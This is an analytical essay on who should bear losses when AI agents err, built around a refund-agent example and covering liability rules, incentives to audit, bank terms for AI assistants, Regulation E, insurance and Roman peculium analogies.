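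The legal effect of a missing record depends on why it is missing. Suppose a customer's lawyer writes to the shop on 20 April about the refused camera, and the next day the manager deletes the March log. If the customer sued in a US federal court, the judge could tell the jury to presume that the log would have hurt the shop, but only if the manager deleted it to keep it from the customer. If the log was instead lost because the manager forgot to switch off automatic deletion, the judge could take only milder steps, such as letting the customer tell the jury about the loss. If the shop had never recorded delivery dates, no presumption would arise under Rule 37(e), but the customer could produce the courier's receipt and the shop would have no evidence to rebut it.

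If the customer lived in the EU and the new directive applied to the agent, she could not use the directive to recover the $500 from the provider, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It does cover the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so she might have a claim for the photographs on her memory card if a defect in the agent led the warehouse to wipe it. The provider would then have to disclose relevant logs or risk a presumption that its software was defective. She might still recover little, because the directive guarantees compensation only for material loss and leaves sentimental value to national law.

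## Weighing whether to accept liability because one can audit

Courts rarely make someone liable merely because they could have inspected. Economists ask which rule would keep the combined cost of harm and precautions lowest. By that test, the power to audit can be a good reason to accept liability, because someone who can see a delegate's mistakes can often prevent them cheaply. But liability can also give that person a reason not to audit.

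The shop already owes its customers their refunds under the contract of sale, but it can choose whether to accept liability for every wrong denial, including the many that no customer would ever prove. The provider has a wider choice because it has no contract with the customers.

### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote about the "least-cost avoider". In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Shavell (2005) describes this as the party, injurer or victim, who can avoid an accident at the lower cost. If that party has to pay for the accident, it has a reason to prevent it, and nobody wastes money on more expensive precautions.

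Three parties might have prevented the 150 wrong denials that began when the shop changed its courier. The customers knew when their parcels had arrived, but the refusals did not show which date the agent had used. The provider could have changed how the agent counts days, but it did not know about the new courier. The shop knew about the courier, had the records and could correct the agent's instructions once for all customers, so it was probably the cheapest avoider.

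Shavell points out that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Often both need to take precautions. The shop has to check its dates, and the customer has to keep the courier's receipt, which she has less reason to do if the shop will pay whatever happens. Many legal systems deal with this by reducing or refusing compensation to victims who were careless themselves.

Preventing harm also costs money. Suppose each review costs the shop $1, which buys about a minute of an employee's time, and the shop pays for every wrong denial that reaches a customer. With the error counts already worked out for each way of reviewing, its monthly costs are:

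| Claims reviewed | Cost of review | Refunds owed on remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| All | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Random 10% | $10,000 | $92,000 | $102,000 |
| Flagged 10% | $10,000 | $52,000 | $62,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged claims is by far the cheapest option. It prevents $48,000 of harm, so it is worth doing at up to $4.80 a claim. Reviewing the other 90,000 claims as well would prevent another $32,000 of harm, or about 36 cents a claim, which is less than the $1 each review costs.

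The shop should therefore let 104 wrong denials through each month and pay for them, even though it could stop 64 of them by reading every claim.

### Paying for all harm or only for carelessness

Under strict liability, the shop pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. In Shavell's basic model, both rules lead to the same precautions. If *x* is what the injurer spends on care, *p*(*x*) the resulting probability of an accident and *h* the harm it would do, society wants to minimise:

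*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

A strictly liable injurer pays both parts of this sum and so chooses the level of care that makes it smallest. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the court requires that level of care, because spending less would make the injurer pay for the harm and spending more would gain it nothing.

The shop would review the flagged claims under either rule. Under strict liability, this would cost it $62,000 a month, the lowest figure in the table. Under negligence, if the court treated reviewing flagged claims as reasonable care, the shop would pay only $10,000 and the customers would bear the remaining $52,000.

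The liability rule affects whether the shop should use the agent at all. Suppose it could hire specialists who never make a mistake but cost $30,000 a month more than the agent, not counting the agent's mistakes or the reviews of its work. Under strict liability the shop would hire them, because those mistakes and reviews cost it $62,000 a month. Under negligence it would keep the agent, because it would pay only for the reviews. Shavell calls this the problem of activity levels. Even careful people do too much of something harmful if others bear the harm that care cannot prevent.

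Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court needs to know only how much harm the shop caused. To apply a negligence rule well, the court must also work out how many claims the shop should have read and find out how many it did read. A good log of the agent's decisions won't show how many the shop read unless the shop logs its own reviews too. Under a negligence rule, a shop that is unsure what a court will expect may also review more than is worthwhile as a precaution.

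Liability matters less when customers can see the risk before they buy, because they will pay less to a shop that often refuses valid claims. But hardly any customers know how often a shop's refund agent is wrong.

### When the delegate cannot pay

Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, compares making only the delegate liable for its mistakes with making the principal liable as well. He finds that the choice makes little difference when the delegate can pay in full and the two can bargain easily, because they will shift the loss between themselves by contract. The choice matters when bargaining is difficult or the delegate cannot pay.

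A driver with $5,000 in savings has too little financial reason to prevent a $500,000 accident, since he can lose only the $5,000. His employer also has too little reason to prevent it if victims can sue only the driver. The business then looks cheaper to run than it is, so it grows too large. Making the employer liable corrects this and gives the employer a reason to supervise the driver.

Software is an extreme case because it has no savings to lose. Using a simple model, Garoupa (2000) shows in *Corporate Criminal Law and Organization Incentives* that the penalties on the employee and the firm together should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, and that the firm should pay whatever part the employee can't. The firm's share might be most of the sum for a human employee, and it is all of it for an AI agent.

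*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, gives an idea of how much money is at stake. In its case, the AI system's share of the fault was 15%. If the law treated the system as an employee, the deployer would take on that share, raising its own from 40% to 55%. If nobody took it on, a victim who lost $500 could be unable to recover $75 of it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) agrees that the economic case for making principals liable extends to people who make and use AI agents, but argues that the law should also be able to hold the agents themselves accountable. The paper assumes that agents will pursue their own goals in ways their principals cannot predict. Even if that is right, a victim cannot collect from an agent that owns nothing, so somebody else still has to be liable.

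Sykes's analysis covers the power to audit under what he calls observability. If the principal can cheaply see how much care the delegate takes, it can give instructions and dismiss a delegate who ignores them. Vicarious liability then works very well, because the party that can bear the loss can also control the care. If the principal sees only whether harm occurred, it must rely on bonuses and penalties, and further penalties don't deter a delegate who would already lose everything. Vicarious liability may even weaken the delegate's incentives, since a principal that expects to pay damages may offer lower wages, leaving the delegate with less to lose. Sykes thinks this rarely outweighs the benefit of making the business bear its true costs.

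He also says that the case for liability depends on how much observation would be worthwhile if the principal were liable, whether or not it actually observes. On this view, a shop that could easily read its flagged claims is a good candidate for liability even if it never reads them. This is the best economic argument that being able to check a system's work is a reason to answer for it, at least where answering for it means paying.

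In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of this research, Kraakman (1998) adds that an outsider may find it very expensive to work out which of a firm's many agents did the harm. The firm may be able to find out itself, or can at least improve its training. A customer whose claim passed through four AI agents is in the same position as the outsider. But Kraakman warns that making principals liable is unlikely to reduce accidents if they can't monitor their agents, and that it adds legal costs.

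The principal is also not always the richer or better-informed party. Sykes gives the example of a railway passenger, who is the principal in the economic sense because the railway performs a task for her. Nobody would make her pay for a derailment. Someone who asks a large company's AI assistant to book a holiday is more like that passenger than like an employer, even if the assistant gives her a log of everything it did.

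### What an informative record is good for

The record can also affect what the principal demands of its delegate. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) summary of contract theory, Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed separately in 1979 that the best contract links pay to every outcome that could provide information about what the delegate did, which is called the informativeness principle. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil companies. When the oil price rises, nearly all of them make large profits, whoever runs them, so a bonus based on profit alone rewards luck. Comparing a company with its rivals gives a better idea of what its head contributed.

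If the shop's contract made the provider pay for every wrong denial, the provider would have to pay for the 150 that followed the change of courier, even though it knew nothing about the change, and it would charge more for bearing such risks. A record of which date the agent used, and who supplied it, lets the contract distinguish these denials from those caused by mistakes in the provider's model. A monthly count of denials would be much less useful, since denials also rise after Christmas.

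This principle explains why the record should affect what the provider owes the shop. It does not show that the shop should be liable to its customers, who didn't choose the provider and can't write the provider's contract. It also doesn't show that any particular record is worth its price, because an informative signal has some value but may be worth less than $1 a claim.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

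We have assumed so far that the shop pays for every wrong denial, but in practice many customers never complain, and others cannot prove their claims. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, the law professor Arlen (1994) argued that when a firm does not pay for every wrong, strict liability can discourage it from monitoring its employees. Monitoring prevents some wrongs, which lowers what the firm expects to pay, but it also produces evidence of the wrongs that still occur, which raises that amount.

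Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. If a firm does not monitor, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of 1/5. If it monitors, only three do, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. With a fine of *F* for each detected offence and a monitoring cost of *M*, the firm expects to pay:

- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*
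- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × *F* + *M* = 1.5*F* + *M*

Monitoring prevents two offences, but it costs the firm more than not monitoring, even if *M* is zero. Raising the fine widens the gap, because the firm loses an extra half of *F* when it monitors.

The shop faces the same problem if outsiders discover only 20% of its wrong denials. Suppose it can either keep thin records or keep complete ones and send every refused customer the dates behind the decision. The second option would let everyone who was wrongly refused prove it and make a claim.

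| The shop's choice | Review | Refunds paid | Total cost to the shop | Loss left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, thin record | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Flagged review, thin record | $10,000 | $10,400 | $20,400 | $41,600 |
| Flagged review, complete record | $10,000 | $52,000 | $62,000 | $0 |

The last option is the best for everyone as a group because it costs $62,000 in total, compared with $100,000 for the first. But it costs the shop $42,000 a month more than doing nothing.

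The middle row shows that exposure is only part of the problem. Even if reviewing created no new evidence, it would cost $10,000 and save the shop only $9,600, because the shop pays for so few of the errors that reviewing would prevent. A shop that expects to pay for one mistake in five has little reason to prevent mistakes, and it has a strong reason not to keep a complete record, since that record could be used as evidence against it.

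Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongs by employees, whom the threat of detection can deter. Reviewing a refund agent's decisions corrects mistakes directly and can remove their cause, so a firm that expects to keep using the agent has more reason to look. Suppose a $10,000 random sample of March's claims reveals the courier fault and makes all 150 wrongful denials provable. The shop now owes $75,000 on them, instead of the $15,000 it could expect to pay if it hadn't looked. Including the sample, the review has cost it $70,000. But correcting the fault saves it $15,000 a month from then on, so it recovers the $70,000 in just under five months. A manager who plans to leave before then may still prefer not to review the records.

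The argument also applies to some precautions more than others. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing from prevention. Policing, such as investigating missing medicine, makes it more likely that someone will detect a wrong. Prevention, such as locking the medicine cabinet, makes the wrong harder to commit without affecting detection. Strict liability encourages prevention without the perverse effect. It would give the shop a reason to test its agent against the new courier's delivery times before launch, since a test on invented claims exposes no past mistakes. The perverse effect arises when the shop examines real claims, because that can expose past mistakes.

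A negligence rule can create a similar problem if it requires proof that the delegate was careless. Kraakman reports Chu and Qian's (1995) argument that the principal then has a strong incentive to withhold its monitoring evidence, because it is liable only if the delegate was careless. Holding the principal liable whether or not the delegate was careless reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

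Firms may also have trouble convincing their employees that they will check. A brokerage can announce that it records calls and reviews them for fraud. But once the brokers have heard the warning, the firm has reason not to listen to the recordings, because listening costs money and may reveal frauds for which the firm must pay. The brokers can work this out and may ignore the warning. The shop has the same problem with the staff who write its AI agent's instructions if they doubt that anyone will open the log.

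### Paying less for harm that one finds and reports

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to charge a firm less if it monitors, investigates and reports properly. They call this composite liability, because the firm pays something for every detected wrong and much more if it has also neglected its duty to look. If *h* is the harm from one wrong, the two penalties are:

- for a firm that neglects the duty: *h* divided by the probability of detection without monitoring
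- for a firm that fulfils it: *h* divided by the probability of detection with proper monitoring and reporting

Dividing by the probability makes up for the wrongs that nobody detects. In the example, the higher penalty is *h* ÷ 1/5 = 5*h* and the lower one is *h* ÷ 1/2 = 2*h*. A firm that does not monitor now expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × 5*h* = 5*h*. A firm that monitors expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × 2*h* + *M* = 3*h* + *M*. A firm will therefore monitor if *M* is less than 2*h*, which is exactly when preventing the two offences is worth the cost.

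The firm must also prefer to report a wrong once it has found one. In the example, reporting costs it 2*h* for certain. If the authorities have only a 1/5 chance of discovering the wrong without its help, a penalty of 5*h* for silence costs it *h* on average, so it will keep quiet. For the firm to prefer reporting, the penalty would have to exceed 10*h*. Arlen and Kraakman therefore require a penalty high enough to make both monitoring and reporting worthwhile.

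By the same formula, if outsiders discover 20% of wrong denials, the damages for harm the shop did not disclose should be $500 ÷ 0.2, or $2,500, which is five times the loss. A shop that never reviews would still pay on only 40 denials a month, but it would now pay $100,000. Flagged review with a complete, open record would again be cheaper. It would still cost $62,000, because the shop would pay the ordinary $500 on each of the remaining 104 wrong denials.

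With a multiplier of exactly five, a shop that had found a wrong denial would lose the same amount on average whether it paid the customer $500 at once or said nothing and faced a one-in-five chance of paying $2,500. The multiplier needs to be somewhat higher for the shop to prefer disclosure. Setting it too high does little harm to a shop that discloses everything, but it could ruin one that a court wrongly suspects of hiding something. A multiplier is also less useful for harms that outsiders almost never discover. If they found one wrong denial in a hundred, the damages for each one found would be $50,000, which a small shop might be unable to pay.

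In Garoupa's model, the state should subtract a firm's reputational loss from its penalty, because that loss already gives the firm a reason to prevent harm. If a shop loses $200 of future business each time a wrong denial becomes public, its penalty would fall from $2,500 to $2,300.

Some US states tried to remove the fear of auditing in another way, by keeping firms' environmental audits out of court. At least 18 had such a privilege by the end of 1996. Arlen and Kraakman criticize this approach because it also prevents the authorities from using the audit against the employees who broke the law. It would be worse in the shop's case, because a privilege that covered the refund log would protect the shop's review by taking away the evidence a customer needs to get her money.

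A more serious difficulty for composite liability is that somebody has to judge whether the firm really checked. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about whether internal compliance programmes work, so lowering penalties for firms that have them encourages cosmetic ones. It finds signs in earlier research that many firms have set these up. A shop could pass a careless inspection by paying someone to click "approve" 10,000 times a month, but it would do less well if the court asked what share of planted errors its reviewers caught. Without that figure, a discount for having a compliance programme is hard to justify, though a discount for disclosing a mistake is still easy to administer.

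Liability can be lowered for firms that monitor without being removed entirely. If monitoring removed all liability, a firm would be back under a negligence rule and would have too little reason to ask whether it should use the agent at all. Arlen holds the same position in later work. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* reports that she opposes letting firms use a compliance programme as a full defence, but supports agreements in which prosecutors defer or drop charges. *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops* reports that she thinks such settlements are probably the best way to get large firms to police themselves.

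A firm that keeps no records shouldn't benefit from their absence either. *Acting with AI* (2026) would generally decide liability by reconstructing how a person and an AI system planned a task together. It accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is truly unavailable, but adds that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. In the shop's case, the court could assume that outsiders discovered few of the errors and set the multiplier accordingly.

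### What a voluntary promise would cost

No law currently multiplies the shop's damages by five, so the shop has to decide without that pressure whether to accept full liability. If it promises to review flagged claims, keep a complete record and pay for every error it leaves, its costs rise by $42,000 a month, or 42 cents a claim. Its customers gain $80,000 a month, or 80 cents a claim. If customers understood this, the shop could raise its prices enough to cover the added costs and still leave them better off.

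Shavell's analysis of warranties suggests that a shop can charge for a promise to answer for its refund agent's mistakes when customers judge the average risk correctly. They then choose the warranty with the lowest total of price and the losses they expect to bear themselves. If they underestimate the risk, a full warranty looks expensive and they may buy from a shop that offers none. A shop will therefore struggle to charge for its promise if customers assume that refund agents never make mistakes, and it may have to bear the expense itself because that is the right thing to do.

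The wording of the promise also matters. An organization that promises "We will pay for any mistake that comes to light" still saves money by not looking for mistakes. Promising "We will pay for every wrong denial and send you the dates we used" removes that incentive, because the organization gives up those savings in advance.

### When being able to audit is a good reason to accept

The shop's power to audit supports accepting liability only if the results arrive in time to prevent some harm. Even a late review can prevent future harm if it leads the shop to correct a recurring fault. But it cannot restore photographs the warehouse has already wiped, so a promise to answer for those needs another basis, such as the shop's decision to let the agent order the wipe.

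The audit must also cost less than the harm it prevents. If the shop sold $50 toasters instead of $500 cameras, its 200 wrong denials would cost customers $10,000 a month. Flagged review would cost $10,000 and prevent only $4,800 of that harm, so the shop should pay for the mistakes without reviewing any claims. Accepting liability would be as reasonable for the toasters as for the cameras, but not because the shop can audit.

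Finally, whoever reads the record needs the power to change the agent or stop it. Reading a random tenth of the claims costs $10,000 a month and directly prevents only $8,000 of harm, so it is a poor investment for a shop that can only correct the claims it reads. If the shop can also correct the agent's instructions, the same sample could prevent $75,000 of harm for every month the courier fault would otherwise have lasted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that deployers keep and document their control over an agent, including the ability to shut it down. That ability is worth less if the shop has dismissed all its clerks and would have to close its refund desk without the agent.

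A storage company that holds the shop's logs may be able to read them easily, but it cannot change any of the refusals, so making it liable would prevent nothing. The traveller with the AI assistant can stop it at any time, but she would need hours to read its log and may not understand what she finds. She therefore has little reason to accept liability for a fault in the assistant, though she may still be liable for the instructions she gave it.

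Failing these conditions does not free a principal from liability. Kraakman notes one economic reason to make a principal liable even when it cannot monitor its delegate at all: the price of its service will then include the harm the service does. For that reason, a shop that could see nothing of its agent's decisions should perhaps pay for all 200 wrong denials. It might then decide that an agent it cannot check is too expensive to use.

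The provider may meet the conditions better than the shop for some errors. If its model misreads a common date format, the provider can find the fault by comparing many shops' logs and correct it for all of them. *Delegation Rights* predicts that providers will spend too little on safety when others bear part of the harm, which is a reason to make the provider pay for such a fault. That is a poor reason to make it pay for harm from the change of courier, because its logs showed only that one shop's parcels had started to take five days.

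## Dividing the loss among provider, deployer and user

The shop and its provider can agree in advance who pays for which of the refund agent's errors. This is harder when the companies involved never chose to deal with each other. The largest American banks faced this problem in the autumn of 2026, when customers began letting AI assistants log in to their accounts. The customer is the principal, the assistant's maker is the provider, and the bank is a third party that may have no contract with the provider. If the assistant pays the wrong person, each of the three can blame another.

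### The banks' restrictions and new terms

Meta launched its personal assistant, Muse, in September 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that by mid-October JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America had all limited what such assistants could do. Citi would not let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers could still share read-only data with some approved services. Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account, and planned to keep its limits until it had settled who was liable for payments that an AI authorised. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank was drafting rules on this with agent developers. The broker Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

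In November several banks changed their terms so that customers would bear the loss if an agent got into their accounts anyway. Citi (2026) warns its customers not to use third-party agents. If they do, it "will consider any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". It also treats access and actions as authorized if they are by someone who obtained the customer's login details after the agent leaked them. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent was following instructions. These terms do not apply to agents that Citi provides.

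PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed customers that week to warn that they would be responsible for everything an AI assistant did, according to Wikitree's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026), a Korean news report. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Its notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests sent through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

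Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes a customer who appoints a human delegate responsible for all of the delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. But the customer can let some delegates view the account without moving money, and each delegate must have a separate username and password, so the bank can tell a delegate's payments from the customer's own. When an assistant logs in with the customer's password, the bank has no separate login record to distinguish the assistant's payments.

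### The federal limit on unauthorised transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rules under it, limit what an American consumer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. Suppose a thief steals a customer's password and takes $2,000. If she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, she loses at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she still has not reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, her liability for any later transfers is unlimited.

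A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card, password or other means of access, the person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. If a customer gives her brother the password to pay a $200 bill and he takes $2,000, the bank owes her nothing.

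Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI assistant is neither. A customer could argue that the exception for transfers made by a person she gave access to doesn't apply, because she gave her password to a program. But an unauthorised transfer also has to come from a person. If the assistant is only her tool, much as the tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website, the transfer is her own. The bank could argue instead that she gave the password to the company that runs the assistant, which is a person, so the exception would apply. She seems to lose on either reading when the assistant makes a mistake.

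*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), published by the Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade group, concludes that the limit may not apply when agents are involved, and that customers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The official interpretation of the exception gives a family member and a co-worker as examples and, as Wikitree notes, does not mention AI. No court or regulator appears to have tested how the exception applies to an AI assistant.

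Theft is different because a customer who gave her password to an assistant did not give it to the criminal who later stole it from the assistant's maker. Under Regulation E, a bank cannot make her pay more because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. The 1978 Act also prevents her from signing away her rights, and if she disputes a transfer in court, the bank has to prove it was authorised. Citi's clause on leaked login details is therefore the part of its terms least likely to survive a challenge. Citi might argue that she made the theft possible by sharing her password, but this sounds much like the carelessness argument that the rules exclude.

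In November, no US agency had taken a public position on bank terms that make customers bear losses caused by AI agents. In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers responsible. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was doing so. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

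### Who can see what the agent did

The banks' best argument is that they cannot check an agent's authority. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, and may not even know that an agent is involved. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank could have told them apart from him.

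| Party | What it can usually see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her request, and the payment once it appears on her account | Choose the assistant, set limits, withdraw access |
| Assistant's provider | The request, the assistant's steps, its messages to other agents | Compare the payment with the request, ask the customer, correct the fault for every user |
| Provider of a second agent | The task as the assistant described it, and the order | Query an unusual order |
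| Bank | Payee, amount and time | Delay or block a payment, offer agents a restricted login |
| Merchant | The order | Cancel it |

The assistant's provider is in the best position to catch a misunderstanding, because it can compare the request with the payment. Citi tells the customer to do the monitoring, but she is badly placed to prevent a mistake. People use an assistant so that they don't have to watch each step, and by the time a payment shows up on the account, the money may be gone. She may also have trouble proving what happened. Citi's terms make the bank's records "conclusive" about who used her login unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary, and the evidence of what she asked for is in the provider's files.

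Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. An assistant could move idle cash from a checking account, which pays 0.1% on average, to one that pays between 3.3% and 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, observes that several banks are also building their own assistants. The banks may still be right about the danger, but a bank that can give a customer's accountant a separate login with limited powers could in time do the same for a customer's agent, and would then see much more of what the agent did.

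Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, wants AI developers to be responsible for payments that go wrong, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Providers can reply that the customer chose which accounts to connect, and that providers cannot control whether a bank offers anything safer than a shared password. They can add that few small companies could afford to offer an assistant if one bad update might make them liable for thousands of payments. Customers cannot negotiate terms with either the provider or the bank.

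Putting the whole loss on one party leaves the others with less reason to be careful. Customers would have little reason to choose a reliable assistant if banks always paid, and providers would lose only some goodwill when the assistant misread a request if customers always paid. It makes more sense for the provider to pay when the assistant departs from a clear instruction, for the bank to pay when it lets a payment through after the customer has withdrawn access, and for the customer to pay when the assistant did what the customer asked.

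For small payments, a cruder rule may be cheaper than establishing which of these happened. Britain has such a rule for scams in which a fraudster persuades the victim to pay. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000, with the victim's bank and the receiving bank each paying half. Digital Transactions (2026) cites these scams, and the American dispute over the payment service Zelle, as cases in which public pressure changed who was expected to pay. It predicts that AI agents will raise the same issues faster and on a larger scale.

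### Indemnities, caps and suing the provider

Businesses usually divide such losses in the supply contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, often one from an outsider's claim. A cap limits the total one party can recover from the other, commonly to the fees paid over twelve months.

Suppose the shop pays its provider $3,000 a month, so the cap is $36,000. An update to the provider's model makes the refund agent misread a common date format, and the agent wrongly denies 150 claims. The shop owes its customers $75,000. It can recover $36,000 from the provider and bears the other $39,000, although it did not cause the fault and could not have corrected it.

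The provider can reasonably ask for a cap, because it earns only $36,000 a year from the shop and has no say over the number or value of the claims the shop gives the agent. But once losses exceed the cap, preventing further harm saves the provider nothing on this contract. The shop might accept the cap for ordinary mistakes and insist on a higher one for faults the provider found in its own logs and did not report.

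A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so a victim who can sue the provider directly may avoid it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and none of them hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

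In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of Mobley's case against Workday to go ahead. US anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and the judge held that Workday could be such an agent if employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants by its own criteria. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

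Suing the provider makes sense especially when a fault shows up only across many deployers. An employer that rejects a dozen older applicants may not notice a pattern, while Workday could in principle compare results across all its clients. But the argument for suing the provider depends on statutes that mention agents. No similar statute covers refunds or bank transfers, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss.

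### Guarantees and insurance

A third party can also agree to absorb the loss. The big card networks promise that cardholders will lose nothing to unauthorised payments, which is more than the law requires. They also give cardholders further rights to reverse a payment. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that the fees merchants pay to accept cards fund these protections. It warns that agents looking for the lowest price may send payments by newer routes, such as digital currencies, that have lower fees and fewer protections.

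A promise to cover unauthorised payments does not help much if the issuer treats everything an agent does as authorised. American Express has gone further with a guarantee for purchases that agents make. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes how the company combines the guarantee with spending limits, credentials that work only within those limits, and a structured statement of what the cardholder wants. The issuer can then check a purchase against the cardholder's stated wishes and limits, which the banks complain they cannot do.

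A card issuer's guarantee on agent payments need not cost much. If one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $2,000, covering every loss costs 20 cents per payment. The cost would rise if cardholders became careless, or if providers stopped correcting faults because the issuer always paid. An issuer can encourage providers to keep correcting faults by charging them for their agents' mistakes or refusing payments from agents with bad records.

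Businesses can buy insurance instead, but some insurers are moving to exclude the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in several kinds of professional cover. A shop's ordinary policy may therefore not cover the refund agent. Since 2025, some underwriters at Lloyd's of London have sold separate cover for losses caused by faulty AI tools.

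Insurers are cautious partly because AI losses can happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The expected total is $1 million. If the losses are independent, about ten shops will claim each year and the total will rarely exceed $2 million. But if all the shops rent the same model and lose money only when a bad update hits them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $100 million. The expected loss is the same, but a small insurer that could cover the independent claims would not survive a $100 million payout.

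An insurer that does offer cover has good reason to check on the shop it insures. It can ask for records before setting a price, and refuse to renew the policy if the shop's reviewers miss most planted errors. The shop may accept this more readily from an insurer than from a court, because the insurer asks before any harm occurs and a good answer lowers the premium.

### A separate account and the Roman peculium

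Robinhood, a brokerage that lets AI agents trade for its customers, limits how much an agent can lose. According to American Banker, the agent gets a separate account, a hard spending limit and an off switch. The customer accepts "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Someone who puts $600 in the account can lose all of it to a bad trade, but the agent cannot reach the rest of her savings.

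Roman law limited a principal's losses in a comparable way. Slaves could own nothing, but a master could let a slave manage a fund, called the peculium, and trade with it. A creditor of the slave could sue the master only for the value of the fund, plus whatever the master had gained from the deal. The limit did not apply if the master had ordered the transaction or put the slave in charge of a business.

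The division of the loss also depended on whether the master knew about the slave's trading. Suppose the fund held 600 coins, all of it in trading stock, and the slave owed 400 to the master and 800 to a supplier. A master who did not know about the trading could take his 400 first, leaving the supplier 200. If he knew, he lost this priority and had to share the stock in proportion to the debts, so he received 200 and the supplier 400. Even then, his liability was limited.

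The peculium legally limited what outsiders could claim from the principal, whereas Robinhood's account is a practical barrier to the agent's spending and doesn't bind anyone who deals with the agent. If an agent with $600 to spend agreed to buy something for $2,000 in instalments, the seller might still be able to claim the other $1,400 from the customer under the ordinary tests of authority.

A legislature could turn the barrier into a legal limit, but the seller would then bear any loss above it and would need some warning. A Roman merchant usually knew that he was dealing with a slave and could ask about the fund. A hotel may not know that an agent is booking a room through its website, so the agent would have to disclose that it is an agent and state the limit. It would also be wrong to let a deployer use such a fund to limit its liability to people who never agreed to deal with its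 agent. Otherwise, the shop could put $1,000 in an account and leave the 200 customers it had wrongly refused with only that money to share.

### Liability firebreaks

A fund limits the size of a loss, but a customer may still not know which company in a long chain should pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to settle this. At set points in the chain, an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. If the agent accepts liability, the principal can claim from one identified party.

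Software has no money, so the company behind an agent must accept liability for the mistakes of the sub-agents the agent uses. The company should be willing to do so for sub-agents it has tested or can monitor, but not for unfamiliar ones. It would also want an indemnity from the company behind each sub-agent, so a sub-agent's price would come to depend on how often it made mistakes.

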